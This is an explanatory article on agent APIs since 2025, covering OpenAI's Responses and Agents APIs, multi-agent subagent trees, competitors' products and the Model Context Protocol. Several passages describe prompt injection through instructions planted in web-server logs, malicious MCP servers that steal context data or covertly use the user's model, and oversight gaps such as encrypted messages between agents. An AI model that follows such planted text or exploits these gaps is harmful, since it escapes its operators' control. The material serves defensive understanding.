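# Agent APIs since 2025 and AI agents that call other models and services on their own

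## What an agent API is and how a chain of model calls differs from one prompt

An agent API is a programming interface through which a developer requests a task and a language model carries it out over several steps, using tools such as a web search, a database query or a terminal command. An ordinary model API takes in one text and returns another. A single request to an agent API may involve dozens of model calls, plus requests to outside services and other agents, and no person writes the steps in between. The main AI companies began releasing agent APIs in 2025.

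People use the word "agent" loosely. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) defined agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". In a blog post the same day, *OpenAI API* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison called this definition "somewhat mushy". It is more useful to define an agent more strictly, as a language model that runs in a loop and chooses its next action based on the results of earlier ones. A run is everything the agent does between starting and stopping.

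### A plain model API

An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. For example, a translation website can send a text over the internet to an AI company's servers, which run a language model on it and send back the model's text. Before the model runs, software converts the input into tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The model handles each token as a number, an index into its vocabulary, and providers count and bill input and output in tokens. A model call is one pass in which the model receives input and returns output.

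The text a model receives in one call is its context. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can use in one call. Michael Bolin, an OpenAI engineer who works on the company's coding agent, Codex, explains this limit in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

In OpenAI's Chat Completions, an interface that much of the industry copied, the model retains nothing from previous calls. The developer's program stores the conversation and sends all of it again with every new prompt, which Willison calls an oddity of the design. The call that produces a chatbot's tenth reply therefore includes the nine earlier exchanges. Each call in such a chat still requires a new message from a person, so the calls end when the person stops writing.

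### Tools and the loop

This changes when the developer's request includes a list of tools along with the text. A tool is software that the model can request, and the developer describes each one by its name, purpose and accepted inputs. In an example from OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, a model receives the question "what is the weather in Paris?" and the description of a tool named get_weather. Instead of answering, the model can return a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives Paris as the location. Tool descriptions take up room in the context, and OpenAI bills them as input tokens, so a long list adds to the cost even when the model uses none of the tools.

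Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model only emits a request, which other software executes before adding the result to the conversation as new text. The software around the model, called the harness, executes tool calls, keeps the history of the run and decides when to stop. Every action an agent takes therefore passes through ordinary code, which a developer can make as strict or as permissive as they like.

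In outline, the agent loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task

repeat:
    reply = model(context)            # one model call
    append reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop                          # an answer, or a question for the person
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = execute(tool call)
        append result to context
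    if the run has reached its limit:
        stop
```

Only one of these lines involves the model, and the rest are part of the harness. Each reply from Anthropic's API includes a label giving the reason it ended, and the developer's loop continues as long as that label is "tool_use". The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, uses up its token allowance or refuses.

That rule doesn't check the work. OpenAI warns developers that a completed stretch of work does not guarantee that every tool succeeded. In the run history of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, and Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to find out what happened. Many developers also add a hard cap on the number of passes, which stops the run rather than only sending an alert.

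The developer, the provider or both may operate the harness. If the tools are the developer's own, the developer's program usually runs the loop, and every tool call requires a round trip between that program and the provider's servers. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs an inner loop on its own servers, so one request may set off several searches before any reply arrives. If the inner loop reaches its iteration limit, the server returns a paused reply, which the developer's program can send back to continue the work. In *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI offered to host the whole harness. The developer names a task, a model, some tools and a computing environment in a single call, and OpenAI also handles recovery after interruptions and maintains the context.

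That upkeep matters because the context grows with every step. The harness resends the history each time, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With prompt caching, the provider stores input it has already processed, and reading it again costs less, but only if the new context begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin explains that when a Codex user changes a permission or the working folder mid-conversation, the harness therefore adds a message at the end and leaves the earlier text alone. An early version of Codex listed outside tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to lose the saving.

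Caching does not free space in the context window. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a condensed version, which the model uses from then on.

### One question, asked twice

Suppose that the owner of an online shop types: "Find out why our website's error rate rose."

If the owner sends the sentence as a single prompt to a plain model API, the model returns a list of common causes: a faulty software release, an overloaded database, an expired certificate, a failing outside service. The model has no access to the shop's systems and cannot tell which of these happened. The owner has to look up the release history and the logs, decide what seems relevant, paste it in and ask again.

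With tools, the same sentence can start a run like the fictional example below. At the third call, the model starts a subagent, an agent that has its own context and takes instructions from the agent that started it.

| Model call | Who wrote the new input | What the new input contains | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, main agent | Person and developer | The owner's sentence; the developer's instructions and tool descriptions | A tool call for hourly error counts |
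| 2, main agent | Model and tool | The model's own request; figures from the monitoring service, which put the jump at 14:05, nearly all of it on the checkout page | A tool call for the day's software releases |
| 3, main agent | Model and tool | The model's request; a record of one release at 13:58, with a programmer's note about payment code | A tool call that starts a subagent, with instructions to study the checkout logs |
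| 4, subagent | Another agent | The main agent's instructions | A tool call that searches the logs |
| 5, subagent | Model and tool | The subagent's request; log lines, some with text that visitors' browsers sent | A report: most failures are timeouts in the connection to the payment company |
| 6, main agent | Model and another agent | The main agent's request; the subagent's report | A tool call that fetches the code from the 13:58 release |
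| 7, main agent | Model and tool | The model's request; code that cuts the waiting time for payments from 30 seconds to 3 | A final answer, with advice to undo the change |

The owner wrote one sentence. Everything after the first call came from programs and the model's own earlier output. The main agent never received the log lines, only the subagent's report on them. This keeps its context short, but the main agent cannot detect a misreading unless it fetches the logs itself.

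The example resembles what the companies advertise. OpenAI's sample code for the launch of its Agents API instructs an agent to investigate a rise in a service's "5xx rate", the share of requests that a web server answers with a failure code. The agent is told to delegate the analysis of releases, errors and dependencies to subagents, with up to three running at a time.

The role label on a message in a context does not reliably show who wrote it. In OpenAI's format, each message has a role, such as "user". But Bolin shows that the Codex harness itself writes a "user" message to state the current folder and command shell. In Anthropic's format, the harness also returns tool results inside a "user" message. Counting the "user" messages in the records of an agent's calls therefore does not give the number of human prompts.

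A chain of model calls is not necessarily an agent. A programmer can write software that has a model draft an outline, checks the outline, and then has the model write the document, always in that order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such fixed sequences workflows and reserves "agents" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. In the shop's case, the model looked at payment code because of the figures in the second call, and nobody had decided on that step beforehand.

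### Three senses of "without human prompting"

People often describe agents as acting without human prompting. The phrase can mean at least three things, which differ in how directly a person is involved.

Most often it refers to the later steps in a run that a person started. The shop owner typed a question, and the six calls that followed needed no more typing. The person may still be watching and can step in. In the Agents API, a message sent while the agent is working steers the current work, and a cancel request stops it.

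It can also mean that a schedule or an event starts the run. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a feature that lets a developer save a prompt once and have Claude Code carry it out every night, when another program sends a request, or when someone proposes a change to a code repository. In one suggested use, a monitoring service triggers the run when errors cross a threshold, and the agent has a draft fix ready before the engineer on duty opens the alert. OpenAI also offers scheduled automations for its Agents API.

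A person approved the saved prompt, perhaps months before the run and perhaps after Claude had drafted it from a description in a chat. Anthropic has the agent treat the prompt as its assignment but not as live input from the user, so the prompt cannot serve as consent to anything the agent does during the run. This seems right, since whoever wrote the prompt could not have known what the agent would find.

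In the remaining sense, another agent starts the run, as in the fourth call of the example, where a model wrote the subagent's whole assignment. A person may have switched the feature on and limited the number of subagents, as in OpenAI's sample code, without ever reading the instructions that pass between the agents.

These senses combine easily. For example, an alert at 3 a.m. can start a run, the run can start three subagents, and each subagent can take twenty steps without anyone monitoring it.

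### What the chain changes

Five things differ from a single prompt, whichever sense applies.

1. Nobody knows the number of steps beforehand. Anthropic recommends agents precisely for problems where it is hard or impossible to predict how many steps the work will take, which also means that nobody can state the price of a run in advance.

2. Errors carry forward. If the monitoring service in the second call had returned figures for the wrong day, the model would have examined the wrong release, and every later call would have built on that.

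3. Outside text enters the context. Release notes, log lines and web pages all reach the model in the same stream as the owner's request, although the owner neither wrote nor read them.

4. Actions have effects. A model without tools can only describe an email, while an agent with the right tool sends it. Claude Code's scheduled tasks act through the accounts of the person who set them up, so colleagues see the agent's code changes and chat messages under that person's name.

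5. Usage no longer follows human typing. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference*, a glossary entry from a firm that studies AI hardware, describes sessions that alternate between model requests, tool execution and waiting, with subagents adding parallel branches of their own. The load on a provider's servers comes in bursts that no one at a keyboard produces.

Reading outside text exposes an agent to prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in material the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction. The shop's logs are an easy target because web servers commonly record the address each visitor requests, and a visitor can request an address that contains an instruction. The model receives the owner's instruction and the visitor's as tokens in one context, and nothing in the tokens themselves establishes which has authority.

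Harnesses try to mark the difference between instructions and data with labels. When an outside program triggers one of Claude Code's scheduled tasks and sends text along, such as the body of an alert, the system wraps that text in a block that marks it as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. Because the label is also text, it works only as well as the model's training to respect it. Limiting what the agent can reach is more dependable, and Anthropic advises users to give each task only the repositories, network access and connections to other services that it needs.

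### Before 2025

Most of the components of agent APIs existed before the products did. In 2022 researchers at Princeton and Google described ReAct, a pattern in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions and receives the result of each action before it continues. In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal the user had typed. It attracted a great deal of attention but often repeated the same steps without making progress.

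AutoGPT had to ask the model for text in a particular format, with no guarantee of getting it. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that tool calls were now part of the API. Developers could describe functions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and get back a structured request, but their own code still had to execute the request and run the loop of model calls. In *OpenAI*, a post about the release, Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of ReAct.

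OpenAI took over more of the bookkeeping with the Assistants API, which it launched at its developer conference in November 2023. OpenAI's servers stored each conversation as a "thread" and processed it in "runs", and the developer's program checked every second or so until a run ended. The product never left beta. OpenAI (2025) described it as an "early take on how agents could be built", from the time before reasoning models, and gave developers a year's notice of its shutdown. The API shut down on 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, which directs former users to the Responses API, released in March 2025.

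## OpenAI's Responses API and its 2025 counterparts

On 11 March 2025 OpenAI released the Responses API, along with three built-in tools and a library for building agents. OpenAI promised to keep supporting Chat Completions, but new models whose abilities depend on built-in tools or on several model calls per request would be available only through the Responses API. This gave anyone building agents a reason to switch.

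### One request, several model turns

With OpenAI's 2023 function calling, every tool call required a round trip to the developer's program. The Responses API removes that round trip for tools that OpenAI runs itself.

Suppose an employee asks a company's travel assistant, "Can I book the Hotel Bellevue in Lyon next week under our policy?" The developer's program sends the question and lists two tools, file search and web search. The model requests a search of the policy documents, which returns a cap of 150 euros a night. The model then searches the web for the hotel's price, gets an outdated page, searches again and answers. That takes four model calls and three searches, but the program sends only one request and receives one response. The response lists the tool calls in order, followed by the answer with its links.

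The chain stops when the model calls a function that only the developer's code can run. If the tools also include a function named book_hotel and the model calls it, the response ends with that call, and the developer's code controls whether to execute it. This lets developers add a checkpoint before an agent spends money.

OpenAI charged for tokens and tools but not for the API itself. Web search cost $30 per thousand queries with GPT-4o and $25 with GPT-4o mini, so twenty searches with GPT-4o cost 60 cents, plus tokens. OpenAI reduced and simplified web search pricing in June 2025, according to its *Changelog*. The company reported that the two search models scored 90% and 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One good search can answer such a question, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent combines information from twenty pages.

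File search searches documents the developer has uploaded to OpenAI. It cost $2.50 per thousand queries, plus 10 cents a day for each gigabyte of storage after the first. Navan, a business travel company, used it to find answers to travellers' questions in their employers' policies. It kept a separate document store for each group of users so that nobody received an answer based on another group's rules.

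### Computer use

The third tool, computer use, lets a model operate software through the screen, which helps with programs that have no API. OpenAI supplies the model, and the developer supplies the computer it operates. The developer's program specifies the screen size and the kind of environment, such as a browser. The model returns mouse and keyboard actions, such as a click at certain coordinates. The program must translate each action into a command on the computer, then send back a screenshot so the model can choose the next action.

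OpenAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for the model, and at first offered it only to selected developers in its higher usage tiers. It added confirmation prompts for sensitive tasks and checks for prompt injection. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on real operating systems, the model completed 38.1% of tasks, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people. OpenAI warned that the model was "not yet highly reliable for automating tasks on operating systems" and recommended human oversight.

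The model did better on browser tasks, scoring 58.1% on the WebArena benchmark and 87.0% on WebVoyager. The 29-point gap between two tests of broadly similar work is a reason not to rely too heavily on either score.

These scores are now old. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with computer use built in and reported that it scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. That is slightly above the human score, but because of the corrections, the 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the current record may be higher. The model from the 2025 launch is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as 23 July 2026 and its replacement as GPT-5.6 Terra.

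There is still a case for oversight, though it is weaker than it was. An agent that scores 75% on a benchmark fails one task in four, and the score does not distinguish stopping halfway from deleting the wrong file.

### The Agents SDK

The Agents SDK (software development kit), released the same day as the Responses API, is an open-source library that runs the agent loop inside the developer's own program. It replaced Swarm, an experimental OpenAI library from the previous year. It also works with other companies' models if they accept requests in the Chat Completions format.

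OpenAI's sample code sets up a shop with three agents. The triage agent's only instruction is to route the customer to the correct agent. It can pass the conversation to a shopping assistant, which has web search, or to a support agent, which has a function for submitting refund requests. For example, a question about which shoes would suit an outfit should go to the shopping assistant. OpenAI calls this transfer a handoff. The agent that receives a handoff takes over the conversation, whereas a subagent reports back to the agent that started it.

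In this design, the developer decides which agent gets which tool. In the sample, only the support agent can request a refund, so a malicious web page that misleads the shopping assistant cannot make that assistant request one. OpenAI's later multi-agent feature does not keep this separation.

The library also includes guardrails, which check an agent's inputs and outputs. A guardrail could reject a customer's message before the agent acts on it, or block a reply that contains a card number. However, a check on the final reply cannot stop a refund that the agent requested earlier in the run. Developers can reconstruct such a case with tracing, the library's step-by-step record of the run.

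### Additions during 2025

In May 2025 OpenAI added support to the Responses API for remote MCP servers, which are outside services that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The developer gives the server's address, and the API calls the server's tools directly. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) also announced image generation and Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code the model writes. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini could now call tools in the middle of their reasoning.

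A developer can require approval for calls to an MCP server. OpenAI's sample code turns approval off, which is harmless because the sample server only offers OpenAI's public documentation. Turning it off is riskier with an unfamiliar server. OpenAI warns that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context, which in the travel example would include the company's policy documents.

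A program that waits ten minutes for a reply has to keep its connection open the whole time. Background mode, also new in May, removed this requirement by letting long tasks run asynchronously, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has upgraded the Responses API with remote MCP servers* explains. In June OpenAI added webhooks, which are messages that its servers send to the developer's program when something has happened, such as the end of a task. A developer could then start a run, disconnect and handle the result when the message arrived, whereas with the old Assistants API the program had to keep checking whether a run had finished.

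In August, OpenAI added a service for storing conversations on its servers. It also added connectors, which are MCP wrappers it maintains to give models read access to services such as Dropbox and Google's apps.

On 6 October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced the largest launch of the autumn, a short-lived set of products centred on Agent Builder, a visual editor in which people connected boxes on a canvas instead of writing code. The set also included ChatKit for putting an agent's chat window into a website, a registry in which administrators managed data connections, and new features for Evals, OpenAI's service for testing models and agents. In the example shown, a customer service message went through a check for manipulation attempts, then a classifying agent, then a branch to one of three specialised agents, and finally a check for invented facts. Most of this is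 a workflow in Anthropic's sense, because the designer fixed the order of the steps and the model had freedom only within each step.

On 3 June 2026, less than eight months later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Agent Builder and Evals on 30 November 2026, while ChatKit would remain. OpenAI recommends the Agents SDK to those who want to keep their workflows as code, and ChatGPT's workspace agents to those who would rather describe the work in plain language.

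### How the work moved to OpenAI's servers

The shift from the developer's program to the provider's servers partly reversed with the Responses API. The earlier Assistants API had stored conversations and processed runs on OpenAI's servers. In its migration guide, OpenAI tells developers moving to the Responses API that their own code now handles trimming the history, running the tool loop and retrying after failures. This gave developers more control but also more to maintain. OpenAI then took these jobs back one at a time.

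| Date | Job that OpenAI's servers could now do | What the developer's program did otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Search the web and uploaded documents, several times in a row if needed | Execute each search and call the model again |
| May 2025 | Call remote MCP servers, execute the model's code, keep a long task going | Relay the calls, provide a machine, hold the connection open |
| June 2025 | Report that a task has ended | Ask at intervals |
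| August 2025 | Store a conversation together with its tool calls and results | Store it, or link each request to the previous response |
| February 2026 | Give the model a command line in a hosted container, compact the context automatically | Provide the machine, decide when to shorten the history |
| July 2026 | Start and coordinate subagents, run code that combines many tool calls | Contain all the coordination logic |
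| September 2026 | Run the whole harness | Run the loop around the model |

The July 2026 update, released with the GPT-5.6 models, included programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that makes the tool calls instead of requesting them one by one. For example, the program could fetch 200 invoices, pick out the three unpaid ones and return only those to the context. This saves many tokens, but the model never reads the other 197 invoices, so nothing in the context will reveal a mistake in the filter.

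### The multi-agent beta

The other July addition lets one request produce a group of agents. If the developer turns on one option, the agent that receives the request, named /root, can start subagents, which can start their own. In OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Multi-agent*, agent names resemble folder paths, so /root/reviewer/tester is an agent that /root/reviewer started.

The agents coordinate through six actions, all of which OpenAI's servers execute:

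- `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and gives it a first task.
- `send_message` leaves a message for an existing agent without setting it to work.
- `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work and starts it again if it has stopped.
- `wait_agent` makes the calling agent wait until something arrives in its mailbox.
- `interrupt_agent` halts another agent's current turn but leaves its context intact.
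- `list_agents` returns the tree of agents with each one's status and latest task.

In OpenAI's first example, a program submits a proposed code change and explicitly requests three agents in its prompt, one to look for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests. The root agent then reconciles their findings and writes a single review. Without such a request, the model would choose whether to use subagents. OpenAI suggests two sentences to influence this choice. One forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, and the other encourages them whenever parallel work would help.

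When an agent starts a subagent, it sets how much of its own context to pass on. Passing on everything gives the subagent the background it needs, but the provider has to process that history again for each subagent that receives it. Passing on only two sentences costs less, but the subagent may misunderstand its assignment.

OpenAI recommends the feature for work that divides into independent parts, such as investigating several possible causes of a failure. It advises using a single agent when each step depends on the one before, or when several agents would write to the same place. Anthropic has published results from its Research system on whether a group of agents gives better answers than one agent with the same budget.

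Any agent in the tree can call a function that runs in the developer's program. Over an ordinary HTTP connection, this can cause a deadlock. The response ends only when every active agent has finished or paused for such a function, and the program returns the results in the next request. If the root agent is waiting for a subagent that is waiting for one of these results, the response cannot end. OpenAI's later sample code avoids this by instructing the root agent to start its subagents and finish its turn without waiting. For most multi-agent work, OpenAI recommends a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, because the program can then send each result as soon as it is ready.

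### How large the tree can grow

By default, at most three subagents can be active at once across the entire tree, including subagents of subagents. The root agent does not count toward this limit, so up to four agents can work at the same time. Developers can raise this limit, and the API sets no fixed maximum. The API also sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents a run creates.

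Suppose that every agent starts three others, down to a depth of four. The root agent starts 3, those start 9, those start 27, and those start 81:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

The run uses 120 subagents, with at most three running at once. If each works for two minutes, the run takes at least 80 minutes. Raising the limit to thirty would shorten the run considerably but cost about the same, because the same 120 subagents would do the same work.

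If every agent starts *b* others down to depth *d*, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. With three each, a fifth level would add 243 subagents and bring the total to 363. The concurrency limit doesn't restrict how many subagents an agent starts, since an agent can start ten that take turns. If every agent starts ten, four levels produce 11,110 subagents.

The total of 120 depends on whether an agent waiting for its subagents still counts as active, which OpenAI does not specify. If it does, a subagent, its child and its grandchild, each waiting for the next, would fill all three places, and no agent at the fourth level could start. The full tree is possible if waiting agents give up their places, or if agents end their turns after starting others and resume later. The figure of 120 is what the documented rules permit, and a typical run will stay well below it. OpenAI's examples usually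 have only two or three subagents on one level.

Some of the other restrictions make a large tree of agents harder to control. Multi-agent runs do not support max_tool_calls, which developers can set in an ordinary Responses request to cap the number of calls to built-in tools. They also do not provide summaries of the model's reasoning. Compaction runs automatically and separately for each agent, so a full context window will not end a run. Developers can therefore control the tree only through their own code, the wording of the instructions, and the spending limits that OpenAI introduced for whole projects and organisations in the same month.

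OpenAI reports one usage figure for each completed response. It attaches an agent's name to individual outputs, such as a tool call or a message, but not to the event that contains the usage figure, because that event describes the whole response. A developer can therefore see that a run was expensive but cannot tell from these figures which subagent was responsible. If a run spans several requests, the developer also has to add up the figures to get the total.

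The developer's program also can't read the messages between agents, because their contents are encrypted. In OpenAI's sample output, even the task that the root agent gives a new subagent is encrypted. The program can record that /root started /root/agent_a and that agent_a replied, but not the text of the task or the reply. If a subagent does something strange, the developer can see its tool calls but not the instructions that led to them. This is a serious gap in oversight, because the feature's main attraction is that no person has to write those instructions.

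Finally, every agent in the tree has access to every tool in the request. The agent that reads web pages in the Agents SDK shop example could not request refunds, but under the multi-agent option it could, unless the developer's own function rejects the request.

By November 2026, OpenAI had extended the feature from the GPT-5.6 models to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it was still in beta, and the gaps in limits and reporting remained.

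### The Agents API

The Agents API, in public beta since 10 September 2026, runs the Codex harness on OpenAI's servers. Its basic unit is a session, which keeps its state between tasks and which the developer can resume later. The basic unit of the Responses API is a single request, so the developer's program has to link a series of requests for longer work. OpenAI designed the Agents API's infrastructure for agents that run for days.

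A session can have an environment in which the agent reads files and runs commands. Developers can rent the environment from OpenAI or from partners such as Cloudflare and Modal, use their own machines, or run the session without one. As with the Responses API, they pay only the usual rates for tokens, tools and rented containers. OpenAI's *Agents API*, the product's overview page, lists two restrictions that will matter to companies with strict data rules. The United States is the only region within which OpenAI can keep the data, and OpenAI does not offer its zero-retention arrangement, under which it stores no customer data. Both restrictions still apply when developers run the environment on their own machines, because the session remains with OpenAI.

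Subagents work differently here than in the Responses API. The default is six at a time instead of three. They all share one file system, so agents that edit the same files must coordinate their changes. They inherit the session's MCP tools and the credentials for them, but only the main agent can call the developer's own functions. This restriction is awkward for some designs, but it can help protect sensitive actions. For example, a developer who implements refunds as a function rather than through an MCP server prevents subagents from issuing them directly.

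Oversight has improved a little. Developers can look up each subagent's saved history and find out which agent ran a given command. But OpenAI still does not promise a full transcript of the agents' messages to one another, and it warns that a completed "create" or "wait" action does not mean the subagent has finished its task.

The harness itself is open source. Outsiders can therefore read the code that coordinates model calls and tools, even though OpenAI operates it.

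### What other companies released in 2025

OpenAI's competitors and the large cloud companies released comparable products within the same year. Some of the launch labels below may have changed since.

| Date | Release | What it lets developers build | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Google, Agent Development Kit | Single agents and teams of agents, written as ordinary code and run wherever the developer likes | Open source; version 1.0 for Python in May 2025 |
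| 19 May 2025 | Microsoft, Azure AI Foundry Agent Service | Agents that run on Microsoft's cloud with hosted tools and company data | Generally available, now under the name Microsoft Foundry |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, code execution tool, MCP connector and Files API | Requests in which Claude runs Python, calls remote MCP servers and reuses uploaded files | Public beta at launch; code execution generally available since February 2026 |
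| 27 May 2025 | Mistral, Agents API | Agents with web search, code execution, image generation and stored conversations, which can hand over to one another | Beta at launch |
| 16 July 2025 | Amazon, Bedrock AgentCore | Hosting for agents written with any library and any model, with memory, identity management, a browser and a code tool | Generally available since October 2025 |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Agent SDK | Agents that use the harness of Claude Code inside the developer's own program | Available; previously the Claude Code SDK |
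| 11 December 2025 | Google, Interactions API | Requests to Gemini models and to Google's ready-made research agent through one interface, with history stored by Google | Public beta at launch |

The products differ most in where the loop runs. Google's Agent Development Kit and the Claude Agent SDK are libraries, so the developer's program contains the harness and the company supplies only model calls. With Mistral's Agents API, Google's Interactions API and Microsoft's service, the provider handles more of the work. Amazon sells the infrastructure around an agent, and customers can bring an agent built with a competitor's library. OpenAI offers both a library, the Agents SDK, and a hosted service, the Agents API.

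If a company loses interest in a product, a library keeps working as long as someone maintains it and the model's interface stays compatible, but a hosted product stops working the day the provider switches it off.

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026. The call that retrieved the messages in a stored thread stopped working too, so OpenAI tells developers who hadn't migrated by then to rebuild their history from their own copies. OpenAI's migration guide had told developers to turn each assistant into a reusable prompt, an object in OpenAI's dashboard that held the instructions and tools. In June 2026 OpenAI deprecated reusable prompts as well, with a shutdown scheduled for 30 November. It now recommends keeping prompts in the application's code, so developers who had followed the guide had to migrate a second time.

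Microsoft had offered a version of the same interface on its Azure cloud and set the same end date for it. Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026) reported that Microsoft was directing customers to its Foundry agent service. The site advised customers to retest permissions, output checks and failure handling, since the move takes more than sending old prompts to a new address.

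In January 2026 OpenAI announced Open Responses, an open specification based on the Responses API that other providers can adopt as a common format. It could make it easier to change the model behind an agent, but hosted sessions, stored files and subagent trees are much harder to move between providers than a request format.

### Documented applications

Most public accounts of what companies have built with these interfaces come from the providers' launch posts. OpenAI chose the customer examples below and published no failures alongside them, so they show what is possible but not what usually happens.

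Luminai, which automates office work for large organisations, used the computer use tool on older systems that have no API. In a pilot with a community service organisation, its agents processed applications and enrolled users. According to OpenAI, Luminai set this up within days, after conventional automation software had struggled with it for months. The difference is plausible, because conventional automation follows a fixed script and breaks when a form changes, while a model can look at the new screen and adapt. However, OpenAI gave no error rate, which would be the most useful figure because the process decides whether people get enrolled and the tool failed on more than six in ten OSWorld tasks at the time.

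Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, used the Agents SDK to build AgentKit, a toolkit that lets agents operate crypto wallets. The toolkit is unrelated to OpenAI's product of the same name. OpenAI reported that Coinbase needed only a few hours to connect its existing functions to a working agent.

OpenAI quoted Jack Weissenberger, the chief technology officer of Ciridae, on the Agents API. He said that the company's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it switched to the API, and that subagents cut its waiting times by a factor of four. The quotation does not include what the evaluation measured or how the old system worked. Shorter waiting times are expected when several agents work in parallel, but the higher score could have come from the new harness, a newer model or both.

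OpenAI has also published complete sample applications. In one, an agent can freely investigate alerts from a company's systems but must request approval before taking any action to restore those systems. In another, an agent answers questions from a company's data warehouse, which it can read freely but not change.

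## The Model Context Protocol and calls to outside services

An agent needs connecting software to investigate a company's alerts or query its data warehouse. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and outside service, so ten applications and fifty services could require 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, replaces these connectors with one format. Each application and each service implements it once, so the same ten applications and fifty services would require 60 implementations.

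MCP standardises the messages between an agent's harness and a service. The operator of the service runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The harness contains an MCP client, which asks the server what tools it has and calls them. The application determines how the model chooses a tool and whether a person has to approve the choice. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

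### One call from start to finish

The specification's own example is a server that reports the weather. If a user asks an agent about the weather in New York, the call works like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list with one tool, get_weather, a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which specifies that the tool needs a location in the form of text.
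2. The harness places the name, description and schema in the model's context, next to the user's question.
3. The model returns a tool call for New York.
4. The client forwards this to the server as a `tools/call` request, shown here without its technical fields:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
  }
}
```

5. The server runs its own code and returns a text: 72°F and partly cloudy.
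6. The harness adds this text to the context, and the agent loop continues.

As with any tool, the model and the server communicate only through the client, which can check every call. But the server's operator writes both the tool's description and its result, and both enter the model's context. The model can't inspect the server's code, so it can rely only on what the operator says get_weather does.

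Errors can add calls to the chain. In another of the specification's examples, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past and returns an error message that includes the current date. The client should pass this message to the model, which can correct the date and try again. The retry requires another model call and tool call, and the user may never learn of the error.

A server can also change its list of tools at any time and notify the client, which then fetches the new list. The tools may therefore become quite different from those the server offered when the user approved it.

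### The July 2026 revision

In earlier versions of the specification, a client and a server opened each session with a handshake, and the server could store information from earlier in the session. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, removes both features, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now contains everything the server needs to process it, so a company that runs its server on many machines can let any of them answer.

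Some services still have to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. A tool named create_basket can return an identifier like bsk_a1b2c3, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. The server stores the basket, but the model has to keep the identifier in its context. If a harness compacts the context and drops the identifier, the agent can no longer use the basket. The server also has to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket, because anyone could copy the identifier.

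A server that needs something from the user in the middle of a call now returns a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) quotes Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, who wants to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

The revision also recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time, which helps prevent the caching problem that an early version of Codex had.

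### Sampling: when the server calls the model

In the weather example, the model calls the server, but sampling lets a server call the user's model through the client. While handling a tool call, the server can send the client a prompt to run through the model, and the client sends back the completion. A server that searches legal documents could use sampling to have the model condense a long judgment before the server returns a result. The model call is then nested inside a tool call, which is part of a run.

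Sampling lets a server use a language model without an account at an AI company. The user's side pays for the tokens. The server can set priorities for low cost, speed and intelligence, each from 0 to 1, and suggest a model by name, but the client makes the final choice. The client may also change the server's instructions to the model without notifying the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) recommends that a person review servers' requests to the model. This could require several approvals for a single question. In the document's diagram of a server that asks the model about the weather in two cities, the user gives four approvals, first for the server's request, then for the model's tool calls, the continuation with the results, and the final answer.

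Without such a review, the user has little protection against abuse. *MCP-DPT* (2026) classifies attacks on MCP and the places where developers can defend against them. In one of these attacks, a malicious server secretly makes the user's model generate content for the server during a tool call, and the user pays for work they didn't ask for.

The maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 revision, so it still exists, but new software should not use it. In their proposal, they gave three main reasons: few clients had ever supported it, it was complicated to build correctly, and it gave attackers a route for prompt injection and data theft. Sampling must stay in the specification for at least twelve months. The next two versions are due in March and September 2027, so the September version is the first that could drop it.

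Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, part of the documentation for MCP's TypeScript library, now tells developers whose servers need a model to call an AI company directly with their own API key. The server's operator then pays, which removes the motive for the abuse described above. But the call no longer goes through the client, which could at least show the user the server's prompt under sampling. The operator doesn't have to tell anyone that the server is calling a model.

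### Agent2Agent

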